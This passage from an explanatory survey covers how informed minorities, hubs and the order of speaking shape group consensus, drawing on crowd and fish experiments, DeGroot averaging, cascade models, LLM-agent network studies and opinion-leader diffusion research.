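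Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues (2008), in *Consensus decision making in human crowds*, tested these predictions on 40 groups of eight people. Each group started in the middle of a circle ten metres across, with 16 numbers around its edge. The participants had to keep walking and stay together, without talking or gesturing. Most received a slip of paper with only the instruction to stay with the group, but the informed ones also had a number to reach.

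One informed person in eight was enough to bring the group significantly closer to the target than a group with none. A second brought no significant further gain in accuracy, though only groups with two reached the edge faster than uninformed groups did. When the experimenters gave different members opposite targets, the larger side usually won:

| Informed people on each side | Trials | Ended at the majority's target | Ended at the minority's target |
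|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 against 2 | 12 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 against 1 | 12 | 75% | 8% |

Two of the three-against-one trials ended at neither target. With two against two, the pair that had started closer together was more likely to prevail, so position mattered as well as numbers. In *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans*, Wu and Sun (2014) simulated later crowd experiments by Dyer's team and also found that the leaders' positions could matter a good deal.

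Informed people can lead in this way only if their behaviour shows where they want to go. In the computer game of *Leadership in Moving Human Groups* (2014), two informed players could draw other players' avatars to a goal by movement alone. In eight games the informed pair did not head for the goal, and no players reached it. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (2026), Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues asked groups of up to ten people to agree on the largest of four sites in a virtual world. Groups with an informed minority succeeded more often and faster, and the informed members moved more independently than the other members.

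Ants choosing a nest show the same link between knowledge and independence. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* (2017) reports that workers who already know a site well rely less on others and commit to it sooner. They therefore do more than their share of the recruiting. They lead because they are harder to sway, and their nestmates don't have to know they are experts.

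These results are not informational cascades. The naive walkers had no private signal that the others' choices could outweigh, and the experimenters had told them to stay with the group. The simulated animals align with their neighbours whatever those neighbours know, so an individual with a firm but baseless preference would lead them just as well.

The experiments on walkers do not rule this out either. The "informed" people had a number that the experimenters had picked at random, so they had a goal but knew no better than the others which target was right. The same is true of the trained fish in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, 2011). The researchers trained six golden shiners to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one. Golden shiners naturally favour yellow, so the minority had the stronger preference.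 When these eleven fish swam without others, the group usually went to yellow. Adding five or ten untrained fish made the group increasingly likely to follow the majority to blue.

In the accompanying simulations, untrained fish tend to follow whichever side is locally more numerous rather than the more determined side, which amplifies even a small majority. As the number of untrained fish grows, the effect peaks and then fades, until random movement dominates. The evidence from real fish consists of 18 trials at each of three group sizes, and the effect appeared only when the minority had the stronger preference. When the researchers trained the majority to prefer yellow, it won 72 per cent of trials, and untrained fish made no difference.

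### Can the others tell who is informed?

Fashion leaders, unlike the fish, depend on the others knowing how accurate they are. Suppose the reviewers believe that the first of them is right 80 per cent of the time, when it is really right only 60 per cent of the time. They all copy it and so are also right 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 70 per cent that each could have managed alone. If they had treated it as no more accurate than themselves, they would have been right 68 per cent of the time in the long run. A leader's undeserved reputation can therefore do more harm than its poor evidence.

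Agents can sometimes work out who is informed from the choices alone. If the third reviewer in a queue rejects after two approvals, the fourth can infer that the third had unusually strong evidence, and should perhaps reject too.

Callander and Hörner show in *The wisdom of the minority* (2009) that following the minority can work even when observers see only how many people chose each option. Suppose two tourists and one local have each decided whether to eat at a restaurant. The local knows whether it is good, and the tourists know almost nothing. You see that two went in and one did not, but not in what order they chose. If the local had come first, both tourists would have copied, and the choice would have been unanimous. If the local came second, they must have disagreed with the first tourist, so the last tourist saw one choice each way and could have joined either. If the local came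 third, the second tourist had copied the first, so the local is the one who stayed out. If the local was equally likely to have any place in the order, the minority in a split like this is right three times in four.

The result depends on the experts being few and knowing much more than everyone else. It also requires observers to reason carefully about how others reason. People who treat copied choices as independent, as participants in experiments tended to do, would follow the two tourists.

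Whoever controls the accuracy of each signal can steer the group, even if everyone knows exactly how accurate each signal is. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner that chooses the accuracy of each agent's signal, at a cost. The planner cannot lie, has no more information than the agents do, and cannot hide the accuracy it has chosen. Agents follow their own signals when the evidence is evenly balanced.

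Suppose the first reviewer had an accuracy of 0.7 and approved. The report is now 70 per cent likely to be sound. A second reviewer with a signal of the same accuracy will follow that signal, and has a 58 per cent chance of approving. A planner that wants approvals can lower the accuracy of the second signal to 0.69, so that the first verdict outweighs it and the second reviewer is certain to approve. Copied approvals leave the odds unchanged, so the planner has to lower the accuracy of each later reviewer's signal too, and pay for it each time.

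A planner that wants correct verdicts never gains by lowering accuracy. It can prevent or break a cascade by giving a reviewer a signal strong enough to overturn the earlier verdicts. After two approvals from reviewers with an accuracy of 0.7, the signal's accuracy must exceed about 0.84. But small improvements can make the group less accurate. Raising only the first reviewer's accuracy to 0.71 would make that reviewer a fashion leader and cut the group's long-run accuracy from 84 per cent to 71.

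Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations with LLMs as both planner and agents. The LLM planner's strategies were broadly like those the theory predicts, but they deviated in ways that suggest the models were not reasoning by Bayes' rule. Planners that accounted for how agents learn from one another changed opinions and welfare far more than planners that considered one agent at a time.

These agents knew how good their signals were. In practice, an LLM agent may have only a label to go by, such as a line in its prompt saying that another agent is a physician. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, separated labels from expertise. They used a general-purpose version of Llama 3 and 14 versions that developers had trained further in fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. Networks of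 48 agents judged 20 statements about what various drugs treat. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their labels, and judged the statement again.

When all 48 agents ran on the general model with the same label, they started in complete agreement, so they had nothing to learn from one another. Giving them random labels made them change their answers more often, but they also reversed themselves more, and agreement across the population barely changed. This is only weak evidence that labels don't matter, because 65 per cent of these runs also began in complete agreement, so agreement couldn't rise.

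Mixing in the specialist models had a much larger effect. Average agreement began at about 70 per cent and rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some agents were now consistently more influential than others, though these differences accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in influence.

In the most direct test, Savcisens and colleagues gave each specialist the label that matched its training, so the medical models were labelled physicians and the mathematical one a mathematician. If the agents deferred to experts they could identify, correct labels should have changed how the population behaved, but the labels had no detectable effect on how much agreement grew or how often agents revised their answers. Differences between agents accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in influence with matched labels, and nearly 6 per cent with random ones.

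Agreement is an imperfect measure here, because a population that followed its physicians could reach the same level as one that followed its chemists. All the models were also small, with 8 billion parameters each, and they saw only labels and counts. An agent that could read its neighbours' reasons might recognise an expert by the quality of the argument.

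## How well-connected agents set consensus in averaging models

In the line of reviewers A to J, F outweighed A because most of the others had no opinion until F's score reached them. A well-placed agent can also dominate a group in which everyone starts with an opinion. Morris DeGroot, a statistician, published the standard model of this in 1974. Each agent holds a number, such as a score for a report, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of its own and its contacts' numbers from the previous round. An agent's weights show how much it relies on each contact and on itself. They add up to 1 and never change.

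To write this compactly, put everyone's opinions in round t into a list x(t), and put the weights into a table W whose i-th row holds the weights that agent i uses. Then

x(t+1) = W x(t).

The opinions converge on a single value if every agent hears from every other, directly or through intermediaries, and if opinions don't circulate for ever. Two agents who each adopt the other's opinion and ignore their own will keep swapping opinions and never agree. Such cycles can't occur if at least one agent gives some weight to its own current opinion.

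The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights in it are the agents' influence weights. An agent is influential if influential agents pay attention to it. To find its influence weight, take each agent that listens to it (including itself), multiply that listener's influence weight by the attention the listener pays it, and add up the results. If s is the list of influence weights, this rule is

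s = sW, with the entries of s adding up to 1.

The vector s is the left eigenvector of W for the eigenvalue 1. Golub and Jackson (2007) point out in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that Google's PageRank rates web pages in a similar way, since a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

### A star of 101 agents

Suppose 101 reviewers score a report out of 100. One of them, the hub, exchanges scores with all the others. The other 100, the leaves, exchange scores only with the hub. Each leaf puts half its weight on its own score and half on the hub's. The hub puts half its weight on its own score and spreads the other half evenly across the leaves' scores, so each leaf's score gets a weight of 0.005.

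Say the hub starts at 40 and the leaves start at 70 on average. In the first round the hub moves to 55, halfway between its own score and the leaves' average. Each leaf moves halfway towards 40, which brings the leaves' average to 55 as well. After that the hub stays at 55, and each leaf halves its distance from 55 in every round. A leaf that started at 90 is within a point of the consensus after five rounds. The plain average of the 101 starting scores is 69.7.

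The hub's influence weight is 1/2 and each leaf's is 1/200. These weights satisfy the rule above. The hub gets 1/4 from itself (half of its own 1/2) and another 1/4 from the leaves (half of 1/200 from each of 100 leaves), which add up to 1/2. With a million leaves, the hub's weight would still be 1/2, and the leaves would share the other half.

If all the starting scores are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the consensus contains as much evidence as a plain average of

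1 / (sum of the squared influence weights)

scores. Here the sum is 0.25 + 100 × 0.000025 = 0.2525, so the 101 reviewers have about four opinions' worth of evidence. If a single reviewer is typically wrong by 10 points, the consensus is typically wrong by 5, whereas a plain average would be wrong by 1. Adding more leaves never raises the figure above four.

The hub's influence depends on how much attention it receives relative to how much it gives. If each leaf gives the hub a share a of its attention, and the hub gives the leaves a total share b of its own, the hub's influence weight is a / (a + b).

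| Attention each leaf gives the hub | Attention the hub gives all leaves together | Hub's influence weight | Opinions' worth of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 4 |
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 1 |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 100 |

A hub can supply half of the consensus even when the leaves give its opinion very little weight, as long as it gives theirs equally little weight in total. If the hub listens much more than the leaves do, it has little influence on the consensus.

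Averaging is a sensible way to use other people's opinions once. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the weights match each source's accuracy, a perfect reasoner would do the same in the first round. Repeating it with the same weights is a mistake, because by the second round half of each leaf's score comes from the hub's original score, yet the hub averages the leaves in as if their scores were new information. Perfect reasoners who knew the shape of the network would pool everything in two rounds. The hub would take the plain average of its own score and the 100 leaves' scores, and the leaves would then adopt that figure, so every agent would have the evidence of all 101 opinions without any extra connections.

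### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson asked which networks let agents who average in this way find the truth. In their model, each agent starts with an independent opinion that is correct on average but has a non-negligible error. They call a society "wise" if its consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of agents increases. They proved that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

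One direction follows from the formula for the star, because influence weights add up to 1 and so the sum of their squares can't exceed the largest weight. If nobody has a weight above 1 per cent, the group has at least as much evidence as 100 opinions provide, and this number grows without limit as the largest weight shrinks towards zero. In the other direction, if some agent always keeps a weight of 10 per cent, a tenth of that agent's error stays in the consensus however many others join.

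The condition is easy to check when attention is mutual and every agent gives equal weight to all its contacts, including itself. An agent's influence weight is then its number of contacts divided by the total for all agents. In a star with 100 leaves, the hub has 101 contacts and each leaf has two, so the hub's weight is 101/301, or about a third. It stays near a third in larger stars. But a hub can have many contacts without having much influence. In a network of 10,000 agents, if the hub has 100 contacts and every other agent has at least four, the hub's weight is at most 0.25 per cent.

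When attention is not mutual, the number of contacts an agent has can be a very poor guide to its influence. Golub and Jackson give the example of agents in a line, where each puts 90 per cent of its weight on the agent before it and 10 per cent on the agent after it. The first agent puts 90 per cent on itself. No agent in the line is a hub, and only the second agent listens to the first, apart from the first itself. Yet the first agent's influence weight is about 8/9 however long the line is, because each agent has only a ninth of the influence of the one before.

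They also give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom, though neither is sufficient alone. The first is balance, which requires that no small group receive vastly more attention from the rest of society than it gives back. The star fails this condition. The second is that small groups must spread some of their attention widely. The line fails this one because each of its agents listens only to immediate neighbours.

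### Prominent groups and the royal family

A few agents can together have too much influence even if none stands out. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it pays it some attention, directly or through intermediaries. If the group stays small while society grows, and each outsider's attention to it never falls below some fixed level, the society isn't wise.

Suppose five commentators receive a combined 10 per cent of everyone else's attention. Their total influence weight is then at least a tenth of everyone else's, or 1/11 of the whole, even if they never listen to themselves or one another. The consensus in a society of a million people would reflect at most about 600 opinions' worth of evidence. If the commentators gave half their attention to one another, their combined weight would rise to 1/6 and the maximum would fall to 180.

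The idea goes back to *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998), which describes a "royal family", a small set of agents whom everybody observes. Unlike in DeGroot's model, the agents learn from results. For example, an endless row of farmers might choose a crop each season. The old crop does well in half of all seasons. The new one does well in either 70 or 30 per cent, and nobody knows which. Each farmer sees the harvests of both neighbours and of five famous farmers.

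The new crop is better, and every farmer starts out between 50 and 84 per cent confident of this, so they all plant it in the first season. There is a chance of about one in 400 that it fails on all five famous farms. If it does, every farmer sees at least five failures and at most three successes, one from each neighbour and one at home. Two more failures than successes is enough to change the mind of anyone less than 84 per cent confident, so everyone goes back to the old crop. The old crop's harvests carry no information about the new one, so nobody ever plants the new crop again.

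In that one season an infinite number of farmers tried the better crop, and about 70 per cent of them did well. Bala and Goyal proved that if the famous farmers' harvests are hidden, so that each farmer has only local information, the society is certain to settle on the better crop. Somewhere along the row a run of good harvests keeps a few farmers planting it, and their neighbours see the results and follow. More connections can therefore make a group worse off. In the star, information was lost because every opinion entered the consensus with the wrong weight, whereas here most of the evidence never reached distant farmers, and the farmers then stopped producing more.

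The farmers use Bayes' rule on the harvests they see, but infer nothing from their neighbours' choice of crop. Even with better reasoning, they might not learn the truth. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) studied agents who reason perfectly, plan ahead and repeatedly observe one another's choices. A royal family can still keep such agents from learning the truth if private signals are limited in strength. The paper's proof that agents learn assumes that each agent observes only a limited number of others, and that anyone who is observed is linked back to the observer by a short chain.

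In *Learning in Networks* (2023), Choi, Goyal and colleagues ran an experiment comparing a royal-family network with two others. Participants saw a private signal and made a guess, then revised it over several rounds after seeing their neighbours' guesses. A wrong consensus was more likely to last in the royal-family network, while disagreement was more likely to last in a network divided into loosely linked communities. DeGroot's model predicts both results. Because the experimenters assigned the connections, the results show that position can matter by itself.

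### Fast agreement and accurate agreement

In an averaging model, how quickly agents agree does not indicate whether they are right. Golub and Jackson show this with four simple societies.

| How agents divide their attention | Agreement | Accuracy in a large group |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among everyone | Immediate | Right |
| All on one agent | Immediate | As good as that agent's opinion |
| Nearly all on themselves, the rest equally among everyone | Slow | Right |
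| Nearly all on themselves, the rest on one agent | Slow | As good as that agent's opinion |

Suppose the 101 reviewers each keep 99 per cent of their weight on their own score and divide the remaining 1 per cent equally among all 101. Differences of opinion then take 69 rounds to halve, whereas in the star they halved every round. But the reviewers' final consensus reflects 101 opinions' worth of evidence, compared with four in the star.

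The speed of agreement depends on a different property of W, its second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute size), which measures how much of a disagreement can remain after each round. It is 0.5 in the star and 0.99 in the slow group. Agreement is generally slow in a society split into groups with few links between them, and fast in a cohesive one. Speed doesn't show how evenly influence is spread, so a panel's quick agreement doesn't show whether its verdict can be trusted.

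### Averaging compared with cascades

An informational cascade and a star network can both leave a large group with only a few opinions' worth of evidence, but they do so through different mechanisms, so they need different remedies.

| | Informational cascade | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|
| What agents observe | Earlier choices, such as approve or reject | Their contacts' current opinions, as numbers |
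| How they update | Once, by Bayes' rule | Repeatedly, by a weighted average with fixed weights |
| Where influence comes from | An early place in the queue | Attention from agents who are themselves influential |
| What happens to unused evidence | Later agents keep it to themselves, because their choices don't reveal it | Every starting opinion enters the consensus, but some count for very little |
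| How a consensus can be undone | One modest piece of contrary public evidence may be enough | Influential agents must change their opinions, or the weights must change |

The last row matters most in practice. One failed public test could end a cascade because the agents knew how little evidence the cascade rested on. Agents who average don't know how much evidence supports a number. Suppose the star has settled on 55 when one leaf finds a serious flaw and lowers its score by 20 points. More rounds of averaging lower the consensus by a tenth of a point. If the hub had found the flaw and lowered its score by the same amount, the consensus would have fallen by 10 points.

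Hidden evidence is also easier to recover from a cascade than from averaging. An agent in a cascade still has its private signal, and an organiser can ask for it. Agents who average overwrite their opinions, so after a few rounds the starting scores are lost unless someone recorded them.

Neither model fully describes how groups behave. Real hubs may have less influence than the formula predicts, and LLM agents may not average at all. Both models also leave out the common case in which people speak in turn, as in a cascade, but treat what they hear as independent opinions, as DeGroot's agents do.

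### Naive agents in a queue

Dasaratha and He (2017) analysed this case in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*. In their model, agents act in a fixed order, and each reports a probability once, after seeing the reports of some or all of its predecessors. Like the agents that Eyster and Rabin studied, each agent assumes that every report it sees is based only on a private signal.

A naive agent multiplies together the odds that its predecessors report and the odds from its own signal. It counts the first agent's signal when it hears from the first agent, and again whenever it hears from another agent that has already used that signal. In general, agent n counts an earlier agent's signal once for every path by which that signal could have reached agent n.

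Suppose each of the ten reviewers sees all the reports before its own. The first reviewer's signal can reach the tenth directly or through any combination of the eight reviewers in between, so the tenth counts it 2⁸ = 256 times. It counts the second signal 128 times, the third 64 times, and so on, down to once each for the ninth signal and its own. The first reviewer therefore has half of the influence, and the first two have three quarters. The tenth reviewer ends up with only as much evidence as three independent opinions would provide, and the thousandth would have no more.

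Now suppose the first reviewer's signal favours rejection by 7 to 3, while each of the other nine favours approval by 7 to 3. The second reviewer's signal cancels the first report, so the second reviewer reports even odds. The third hears one unfavourable report and one neutral one, adds its own favourable signal, and also reports even odds. So does every later reviewer, including the tenth, although a perfect reasoner with all ten signals would put the odds of soundness at about 880 to 1. If the first two signals had both been unfavourable, the tenth reviewer would have been practically certain that the report was unsound, despite the other eight being favourable.

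Dasaratha and He proved a counterpart of Golub and Jackson's theorem for agents who act in a queue. Provided that late agents are linked to early ones, the group learns the truth if and only if every agent's influence shrinks to zero further down the queue. This rarely happens, because at least one early agent keeps a lasting share of the influence whenever all but a finite number of agents observe more than one predecessor.

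Equal attention therefore works well when a group speaks simultaneously but badly when its members speak in turn. If everyone in DeGroot's model gives everyone else the same weight, the plain average emerges immediately. In a queue, the same rule gives the first speaker half the influence, because everyone who comes later has already heard that speaker. DeGroot's weights also have to add up to 1, so hearing from more people can't make an agent more certain. This limit doesn't apply to a naive agent in a queue, whose confidence grows with each report it hears.

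Giving less weight to predecessors' reports helps in the long run. Suppose each agent gives every report only a fraction q of its full strength. The first agent's influence weight is then q / (1 + q), and a long queue accumulates as much evidence as (q + 2) / q opinions. The last column below applies when a lone agent would be right 69 per cent of the time.

| Strength given to others' reports (q) | First agent's influence weight | Opinions' worth of evidence | Chance that the group becomes certain of the wrong answer |
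|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 19% |
| 3/4 | 43% | 3.7 | 17% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 9 | 7% |
| 1/20 | 5% | 41 | under 0.1% |

The gain takes time. At q = 1/20, the tenth agent has only 2.3 opinions' worth of evidence, compared with three at full strength. If q is zero, the agents learn nothing from one another. Close attention may work better in a short queue, even though it makes a long queue more likely to go wrong.

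Divisions between groups have a similar effect. Dasaratha and He split the queue into two communities whose members give different amounts of attention to their own community and the other. When agents shift attention from the other community to their own, keeping the total constant, the society is less likely to end up certain of the wrong answer, because the two communities take longer to agree and more independent evidence comes in before they do. This works only because agents can report how sure they are. If they can only approve or reject, the two communities may disagree for ever, even though each sees an unlimited number of agents in the other choosing differently.

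### An experiment on sparse and dense networks

In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), Dasaratha and He tested the prediction that more connections make late agents less accurate. They recruited 1,040 people online and arranged them in queues of 40. Each person received a private signal, saw the guesses of some predecessors, and guessed which of two states was true. Each person had a 1/4 chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess in the 130 sparse networks and a 3/4 chance in the 130 dense ones. Participants knew this probability but not who had seen whom. Someone who used only the private signal would be right 69 per cent of the time.

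Dasaratha and He had decided in advance to compare the last eight people in each queue:

| | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Last eight people, main experiment | 77.9% right | 73.3% right |
| Prediction if everyone is fully naive | 88% | 78% |
| Last eight people, when those they saw had guessed alone | 68.2% | 72.5% |

Watching others improved accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse networks and by 4.1 in the dense ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. People went against their own signals about equally often in both kinds of network (138 and 136 times), but when they did so they were right 82 per cent of the time in sparse networks and 71 per cent in dense ones. So people in dense networks were no more inclined to follow others, but the guesses they followed were worse.

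The third row comes from a second experiment with 624 people, in which the first 32 in each queue saw nobody. The last eight saw some of those 32 and nobody else, so the guesses in front of them shared no source. Extra connections now improved accuracy. This is good evidence that the harm in the first experiment came from double counting, and not from some general difficulty in handling many guesses at once. (Accuracy was lower overall in the second experiment, perhaps because the first 32 faced fewer questions testing whether they had understood the instructions.)

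Other results supported the theory less clearly. A misleading signal among the first eight people did more damage in dense networks, as the theory predicts, but the evidence for this was weak. In both kinds of network, people were less accurate than fully naive agents would have been because they relied more on their own signals, as Weizsäcker had found. Density made no significant difference to accuracy averaged over all 40 positions, because people in the first half of the queue did slightly better with more connections.

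### What perfect reasoners do on networks

A perfect reasoner corrects for shared sources, which can require giving some people negative weight. Suppose the second and third reviewers have each seen only the first reviewer's report, and the fourth sees all three. The second and third reports both include the first reviewer's evidence. To count that evidence once, the fourth reviewer has to add up the evidence in those two reports and subtract the first. If the second and third reports stay the same, a more favourable first report should make the fourth reviewer less inclined to approve.

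In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) worked out when Bayesian agents learn the truth. Each agent chooses once between two options, after seeing the choices of a random set of predecessors whose identities it knows. If private signals can be arbitrarily strong, the group learns the truth on almost any network, provided late agents don't depend forever on the same few early ones. They call a finite group "excessively influential" if infinitely many agents each have at least some fixed positive probability of seeing no choices from outside it.

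The proof relies on a simple strategy. An agent can always copy the most recent predecessor it sees and be right as often as that predecessor. If it departs from that choice only when its own signal is strong enough, it will be right slightly more often. As long as the copied agents are fairly recent, these improvements accumulate along the queue until the error disappears.

This standard for excessive influence is much harder to meet than the standard for prominence in an averaging model. If everyone sees the first agent and one other predecessor chosen at random, the first agent is as visible as any royal family. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the group still learns the truth, because everyone knows that the first agent's choice has affected the others and allows for that influence. Highly visible agents may slow learning without preventing it.

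Too few connections can prevent the group from learning the truth. Suppose each agent sees three predecessors on average, however long the queue, and each predecessor is equally likely to be among them. About 5 per cent of late agents then see nobody and have to guess from their own signals, so the error rate never reaches zero. If the average number of visible predecessors grows with the length of the queue, even as slowly as its square root, the group learns the truth.

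When the strength of private signals is limited, perfect reasoners usually fail too, both when everyone sees all earlier choices, as in the cascade model, and when everyone sees at most one. An exception occurs when the n-th agent sees nobody with probability 1/n and sees every earlier choice otherwise. The agents who see nobody, or blind agents, become steadily rarer, with about seven among the first thousand and 14 among the first million, yet the group eventually learns the truth. In a long run of copied approvals, only a blind agent would reject. Blind agents reject more often if approval is wrong than if it is right, so a late agent can tell which is the case by counting rejections. This is Sgroi's guinea-pig scheme with the guinea pigs scattered at random and very few of them needed. However, the queue of agents would have to be extraordinarily long to benefit.

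These results assume that whom one agent sees is independent of whom another sees. Lobel and Sadler (2015), in *Information diffusion in networks through social learning*, dropped this assumption, which fails when, for example, a review is visible either to everybody or to nobody. They introduced a weaker standard of success than learning the truth and proved that, when the sets of visible predecessors are independent, a minimal level of connection is enough to meet it.

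The reasoning may be the least realistic part. Dasaratha and He knew of no practical way to compute how often perfect reasoners would be right in their experiment, which had only 40 agents and two options. They could calculate only a minimum, by assuming that each agent combines its own signal with the most recent guess it can see. Even with this simple strategy, agents at the end of a dense queue would have been right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the participants.

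## Whether well-connected people steer real groups

In an averaging model, the hub of a star network can have half the influence on the consensus, however many other agents there are. Sociologists made a similar claim about real societies some twenty years before DeGroot published that model. Paul Lazarsfeld, Elihu Katz and their colleagues had noticed that people often influenced one another's choices more than newspapers or radio did. They proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to a minority of opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else. Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in a 1955 book based on a study of women in Decatur, Illinois.

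Their opinion leaders were people likely to influence those immediately around them, such as a neighbour who follows politics closely or a friend who knows about clothes, rather than celebrities or officials. Some owed their influence to knowledge, others to respect or to the number of people they knew, so the idea covered both informed minorities and hubs. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the later research and concluded that it had largely confirmed the hypothesis and refined it considerably.

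Researchers came to identify opinion leaders mainly by counting their contacts. This suited public health campaigns, which could recruit the best-connected people in a village or school and let them persuade the rest. The campaigns had reason to expect success from the work of Everett Rogers, a leading theorist of how innovations spread. New practices typically follow an S-shaped curve, spreading slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and Rogers thought the fast phase began once opinion leaders adopted a practice and told others. But Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, pointed out that the same curve appears in models where everyone is identical, so the curve isn't evidence that opinion leaders cause the fast phase.

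### The threshold rule

Watts and Dodds accepted that some people influence more of their acquaintances than others do, but doubted that this lets them determine what a whole society does. They used simulations to find out when it would.

The simulation has 10,000 people with randomly chosen contacts. One person switches from option A to option B, and each of the others switches once the share of their contacts who have switched reaches some threshold. Nobody has a private signal about which option is better, so this is a sharing cascade.

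Suppose everyone switches once 18 per cent of their contacts have. A person with five contacts switches as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20 per cent. A person with six contacts needs two of them to switch first, and a person with 50 needs nine. People with few contacts are therefore easier to influence than hubs.

A cascade can spread widely from one person only if enough people are easily influenced and those people are linked to one another. If people have three contacts on average, about 92 per cent of them will switch after a single contact does. Each link that carries the change then leads to about 1.9 further links on average, so the cascade can grow. If people have ten contacts on average, only 7 per cent are so easily influenced, and each link leads to about 0.1 further links, so the cascade dies out. Cascades also fail in very sparse networks, because the people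 in them are split into separate groups. With this threshold, large cascades are possible when the average number of contacts is between about one and just under six, a range Watts and Dodds call the "cascade window".

The study classed the best-connected 10 per cent of people as influential. When the average person had three contacts, influential people had about six, yet the cascades they started were barely larger than average. Someone with three contacts already has a good chance of reaching the large connected group of easily influenced people, so three more contacts add little. Large cascades were possible only within a certain window of conditions, and outside it nobody could start one, however well connected. Influential people had a clear advantage only near the edges of that window, where large cascades were barely possible.

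### Which assumptions weaken the hubs

The threshold rule puts hubs at a disadvantage because it assumes that a person who influences many people also listens to many. Watts and Dodds therefore tried a model from epidemiology, in which each contact with an adopter carries a separate chance of conversion, so hubs are easier to convert than other people. Hubs still started only slightly larger cascades than average people did, because average people's cascades grew too. In sparse networks, however, the very best-connected people became important among those converted first.

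They also tried a more unequal network, in which the best-connected person had 119 contacts instead of 12. At the sparse edge of the window, the best-connected 10 per cent started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they had only about six times as many contacts as average. But these cascades were smaller on average than those started by ordinary people in the more equal network, because concentrating the contacts on a few people left everyone else with too few to pass the change on.

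Even 119 is a small number by the standards of social media. Watts and Dodds excluded journalists, bloggers and other people who influence others through media, and knew of no study showing that one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. Someone with a million followers need not listen to any of them, so having more influence may not make a person harder to influence. Watts and Dodds's objection is strongest for the face-to-face influence that Katz and Lazarsfeld had in mind.

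### Recruiting hubs in villages

Watts and Dodds started each cascade with one person, but a real campaign can recruit many. In *The Influence “Paradox”*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) simulated networks of 100 people who had seven contacts on average and adopted once at least 15 per cent of their contacts had. Someone with seven contacts needs two of them to adopt first, since one in seven is 14 per cent.

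When the ties were random, recruiting the ten best-connected people led everyone to adopt. When the same number of ties was concentrated on a few hubs, adoption stopped at slightly over half. A person on the edge of such a network may hear about the new practice from a hub but has few other contacts to reinforce the message. This doesn't matter if one contact is enough, as with many diseases. In the simulations, concentrating ties on hubs increased the advantage of recruiting the best-connected people over recruiting people at random when the threshold was below about 12 per cent, and reduced it when the threshold was higher.

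Hsiao and Christakis then reanalysed a 2015 trial in Honduras that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. For each product, the trial's researchers had recruited the most frequently named 5 per cent of people in nine villages. Fewer people took up chlorine in villages where ties were more concentrated on hubs. Multivitamins did not show this pattern. Their uptake may have been slightly higher in such villages, but this was mainly due to a single village.

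This fits the simulations if chlorine needs more social reinforcement than vitamins do. Take-up was lower for chlorine, at around 55 per cent compared with 61 to 74 per cent for vitamins, but people may just have wanted chlorine less. Nobody assigned the villages their social networks, so other differences between the villages could also explain the result. Hsiao and Christakis found that the result held when they controlled separately for village size and for how often hubs were linked to other hubs, but nine villages per product is a small sample.

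### How little advertising it takes

All these simulations let people learn only from their contacts. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential*, added advertising. In each step of their model, the probability that a person adopts is

α + β × (share of the person's contacts who have already adopted),

where α is the strength of advertising and β is the strength of word of mouth.

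One set of simulations, on networks of 1,000 people, compared spread from a random person with spread from the most central one, meaning the person who lies on the largest number of shortest paths between others. With strong word of mouth and no advertising, spread from the central person reached half the network more than twice as fast. In real email networks from Enron and the Democratic National Committee, the advantage was about tenfold. In a "small world" network, where people have similar numbers of contacts, it was trivial.

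Rossman and Fisher expressed advertising as a percentage of the level that saturates the network within 100 steps in half of all simulations. At 0.26 per cent of that level, the hub's advantage had already fallen sharply, and above 3 per cent it had almost disappeared. The same decline occurred in every network they tried, including one of more than 500,000 Twitter users.

This advertising is very weak. If saturation means that all 1,000 people adopt through advertising alone, the full level gives each person about a 7 per cent chance of adopting per step. At 0.26 per cent of that level, advertising produces roughly one adopter every five or six steps in the entire network. But each of these adopters is a new starting point, and once there are several, the position of the first starting point matters little.

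The result concerns only how the starting point affects the speed of spread, because everyone in the model eventually adopts. A hub that lies on many paths will probably adopt early and pass the practice on even if the campaign started elsewhere, so hubs may still do much of the spreading even though recruiting one saves little time. When Rossman and Fisher recruited several well-placed people, the initial advantage over the same number of random people was much smaller than with one hub, but advertising eroded it less.

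They see their findings as a return to the early two-step flow theory, in which many minor opinion leaders pick up ideas from the media and pass them on locally. On that reading, it was a mistake to shift the focus from many local leaders to a few central ones.

### Who starts cascades online

Online platforms let researchers observe real sharing cascades on a scale that was impossible in Decatur. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) tracked 74 million events in which links spread among 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. The largest cascades tended to start with users who had many followers and whose earlier posts had spread widely. Links that people rated as more interesting also tended to spread further.

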